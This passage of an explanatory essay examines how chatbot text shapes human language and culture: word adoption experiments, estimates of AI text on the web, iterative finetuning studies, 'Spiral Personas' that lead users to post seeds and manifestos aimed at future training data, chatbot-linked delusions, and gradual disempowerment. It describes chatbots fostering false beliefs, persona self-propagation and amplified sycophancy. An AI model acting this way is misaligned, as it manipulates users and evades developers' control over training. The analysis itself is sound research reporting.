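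An experiment with 496 people makes it more plausible that chatbots caused the rise. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud, using the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other word 23% of the time. Only 3% of participants had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary. People pick up words from each other to a similar degree, so chatbots don't seem unusually influential in this respect. But millions of people talk to the same few models, which Yakura and colleagues compare to early broadcasting.

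This is good evidence that model text can change what people say without anyone intending it. But picking up a word like "meticulous" is harmless and doesn't mean a person's beliefs have changed. It is also reassuring that the use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell to 15% below the expected level in science and technology podcasts. By then people had begun to recognise it as a chatbot's word, and some probably avoided it for that reason. OpenAI's newer models also use it less. "Boast" and "showcase", which attracted less attention, have stayed common. People can react against an influence once they recognise it, but a wrong date is harder to notice because it looks no different from a correct one.

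The historian Ada Palmer and the security expert Bruce Schneier fear that language will become narrower. In *The Language of AI Could Change How Humans Speak* (2026), they point out that models learn from writing and scripted speech but see very little ordinary conversation, which makes up most of human language. Surviving Latin shows how badly a small sample can mislead. Cicero wrote about a tenth of it, and his works contain 70% of the surviving uses of the Roman word for "republic", so modern readers may overestimate how much the Romans cared about theirs. If people adopt the models' habits and later models learn from those people, the distortion could grow. Palmer and Schneier cite a University of Coruña study that found machine-generated text has a smaller vocabulary and less varied sentence lengths than human text.

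The podcasts support only part of this fear. Words that ChatGPT favours became more common, but words it avoids did not become rarer to the same degree. So far, people seem to have gained words without losing many, though a slow loss might not show within a few years.

Shared habits can also be useful. Communications of the ACM's *Role Reversals* suggests that AI could lead people to communicate more clearly, concisely and politely, and the drift away from rudeness in the telephone game makes this somewhat plausible. Models also help people who write English as a second language to produce formal prose, although Yakura and colleagues note that readers may look down on these writers if they recognise words typical of chatbots. These benefits are also mostly predictions, and the evidence for them is no better than the evidence for a narrower language.

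### How much of the web models write

Estimates of the share of online text written by models range from a tenth to a half, mostly because they measure different things. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined 5.1 million pages in many languages and corrected for errors in AI-text detection. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) used almost half a million English-language pages. The company Graphite looked only at articles and lists, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

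| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages in August 2026 that a model wrote or edited | About 24% |
| Pew Research Center | English-language pages in July 2026 with signs of AI authorship | About 10% |
| Pew Research Center | Dated English-language pages published since ChatGPT's release | Over a third |
| Graphite | New English-language articles written mainly by AI, since early 2025 | About half |

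Pew's two figures differ because most of the web is older than ChatGPT, according to The Next Web (2026). The higher figure is less certain because only 10 to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and Pew Research Center warns that these pages are not a random sample. The gap between Pew's 10% and the 24% found by Visokay and colleagues is harder to explain. Visokay and colleagues counted pages that a model had only edited and allowed for AI text that detectors miss, both of which would raise their estimate. But they also found more AI text in English than in other languages, which should have made Pew's figure higher.

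Graphite's share has been level since early 2025, while the share found by Visokay and colleagues has been rising faster, by 8.1 percentage points a year compared with 4.6 before. Both can be right, because if models keep writing half of all new articles, their share of all existing pages will keep rising towards a half.

None of these figures shows how much of the text is false, or whether anyone reads it. Visokay and colleagues do provide a clue about readers, because they ranked websites by how many other well-connected sites link to them. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the top group, which includes the Internet Archive and the *Financial Times*, and on 27.5% in the bottom group, which includes a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. The two lowest groups accounted for almost four-fifths of the growth in AI text since late 2021.

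### Models that learn from models

Future models will train on some of these pages, so a quirk could grow stronger with each generation. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this on small models in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave a model a trait such as sycophancy, superstitious optimism or a mystical manner they called "bliss", had it generate text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated this.

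When every generation started again from the original model, the trait usually stayed the same or faded. In the version closest to training on web pages, it grew in only 12 of 270 trials, mostly when there was very little training text. Growth also tended to ruin the writing. In one model, the good-luck trait became so strong that the answers were almost entirely emojis.

The result was different when the researchers kept training the same model with a form of preference training that treated its latest answers as preferred and the original model's answers as rejected. Traits such as bliss then reliably became stronger, in some runs almost as strong as they could get. The researchers had assumed this preference, so the experiment doesn't show that real users have it. But it suggests that copying alone mostly preserves a quirk, while repeatedly selecting for it makes it grow. That is a reason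 to worry more about how developers use ratings than about how much model text is on the web. However, the experiments were tiny compared with commercial training, and the researchers mostly tracked manners and attitudes, not individual facts like the museum date.

### Personas that lead people to post

In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) describes what looks like a complete cycle of memetic evolution. According to Lopez, many ChatGPT users began to report around April 2025 that their chatbots had "awakened". The chatbots had taken on names and personalities and wrote mystically about consciousness, recursion and, above all, spirals. Lopez calls these characters Spiral Personas.

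Users often posted on their personas' behalf. Some shared "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Others made "spores", longer files that could restore a particular persona, sometimes on another company's model. Some published manifestos explicitly to get them into the training data of future models. Lopez tried a few seeds on the newer GPT-5, and about half of them produced the intended kind of persona.

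Lopez calls the relationship parasitic when it harms the user, for example by encouraging false beliefs. A tapeworm harms its host without intending to, and Lopez thinks the personas most likely also arose mainly without a plan, but takes seriously the possibility that some act deliberately.

Lopez found the cases without using AI, by reading through hundreds or perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts. In the comments on the post, Lopez mentions 115 recorded cases, admits that the data collection was not very organised, and guesses that the total is between 2,000 and the tens of thousands. CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, Lopez's March 2026 update, adds that about 30% of cases led to a project such as a website or a campaign for AI rights. About half of the accounts Lopez was following stopped posting this material after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, although OpenAI restored the model within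 days.

These cases show that the pattern exists, but not how common it is. They leave out people who kept their persona to themselves and people who tried a seed and found it silly. Lopez lists heavy cannabis use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism among the strongest predictors, but had no comparison group of similar users without a persona. Lopez also found few full transcripts, so it is often unclear whether the chatbot or the user introduced the mystical theme.

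One commenter objected that these users may just be misguided altruists who believe a sentient being needs their help, and that anyone who believed this might post strange texts on Reddit too. The commenter compared Lopez's account to describing Christianity as an unusual text that gets people to build churches, without mentioning what Christians believe. Lopez replied that a host's good motives don't make a parasite harmless. That seems right, but so does the commenter's further point that nobody can predict which texts will spread without knowing why people choose to spread them.

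Sperber's objection also applies here. Lopez reports that GPT-4o would start writing about spirals without a seed, and that some users were upset to find insights they had thought were their own in strangers' posts. Much of the resemblance between personas may therefore come from the model they share. If so, a seed mostly triggers a tendency the model already has, as one person's laughter triggers another's, and removing seeds from the internet would not remove that tendency.

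Text can also carry a persona from one model to another. People wrote a great deal about Sydney, the moody character of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) presents 4,536 fables by 12 models. Each model wrote some fables with Sydney's original instructions, some with only the sentence "You are Sydney", and some with neither. If the short sentence alone brings out the character, the model presumably learned the character from what people had posted.

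Accounts of Spiral Personas overlap with reports of delusions that chatbots seem to have encouraged, although Lopez considers psychosis the exception among these cases. According to Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, there is too little research to tell whether such delusions are a new phenomenon or a new outlet for existing psychotic tendencies. Stevie Chancellor, a computer scientist quoted in the article, thinks both can be true.

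In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its 800 million weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. This doesn't show that ChatGPT made any of them ill, since more than 0.07% of adults have a psychotic disorder anyway. To measure the effect of chatbots, researchers would have to compare users with similar people who don't use chatbots, or follow users over time.

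### When culture no longer depends on people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the economy, governments and culture have served people's interests partly because they could not function without people. As AI takes over more of the work, that dependence weakens, and people may slowly lose influence even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

The argument about culture is that every song, custom and belief has until now needed people to create it, like it and pass it on. A custom that killed all its followers would have died with them. This dependence never guaranteed that culture was good for people, but it limited how bad culture could become. AI systems can now write texts, choose which ones people see, summarise them and discuss them with each other. As they take over more of these steps, ideas can increasingly spread because they suit the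 systems or the companies' measures of success, whether or not they benefit anyone. People may also find it hard to object, because the same culture shapes what they want.

*Persona Parasitology*, a reply to Lopez, makes a similar point with an analogy from biology. A parasite that passes directly from host to host usually does better if it leaves the host well enough to meet others, while one that survives in soil or water can do more damage and still spread. Likewise, a persona that depends on a long relationship needs a user who can still function, but a manifesto meant for training data needs its author only until it is online. If ideas pass between AI systems alone, nothing selects against those that harm people. The replicator here is the underlying pattern of text, so even a sincerely kind persona can belong to a pattern that does harm.

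The post also predicts that, if the analogy is sound, personas that spread by different routes should be clearly distinct by late 2026. If they still all look alike, that counts against the analogy. Testing this would require regular counts of the variants, which Lopez's informal collection can't provide. The post also acknowledges that texts mix far more freely than genes and that developers can replace the models within months.

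The weakest step in the argument about culture is the claim that dependence on people has kept it reasonably safe. Smoking spread around the world even though it killed millions, because most smokers lived long enough to pass on the habit. *Mind Viruses* also gives some reason to doubt that ideas passing between AI systems are free of human selection. Harmful ideas spread less well among the agents, presumably because developers had trained the models to reject them. If this is typical, people are still selecting, but they are employees of a few companies instead of millions of readers and listeners, and whether that is an improvement depends a good deal on the companies.

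### Limited attention

In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. The internet already contained far more falsehood than anyone could read. Most people saw little of it, and the small group who saw a lot went looking for it. They concluded that attention and demand limit the spread of falsehood, so making it easier to produce should change little. This complements Mercier's argument that people are hard to persuade, since a text has to be read before it can persuade anyone.

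The web estimates fit this objection fairly well. *Prepare for the Textpocalypse* described a possible future in which machine-written text was so plentiful that human prose became the exception. Machine-written text is now plentiful, but it is most common on the sites with the fewest links from other sites. Suppose, for illustration, that people do 90% of their reading on sites like those in the best-connected group and 10% on sites like those in the bottom group. Then about 13% of the pages they read would contain AI text, compared with 24% of pages on the web as a whole.

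The objection applies much less to chatbots. A propagandist has to compete for attention, but someone who asks a chatbot a question has already decided to read the answer. The person who asked about the Marley museum wanted a date, not a falsehood, but the chatbot gave the wrong date. The people in the word experiment weren't looking for a new word for "cup" either. They picked it up while paying attention to a game.
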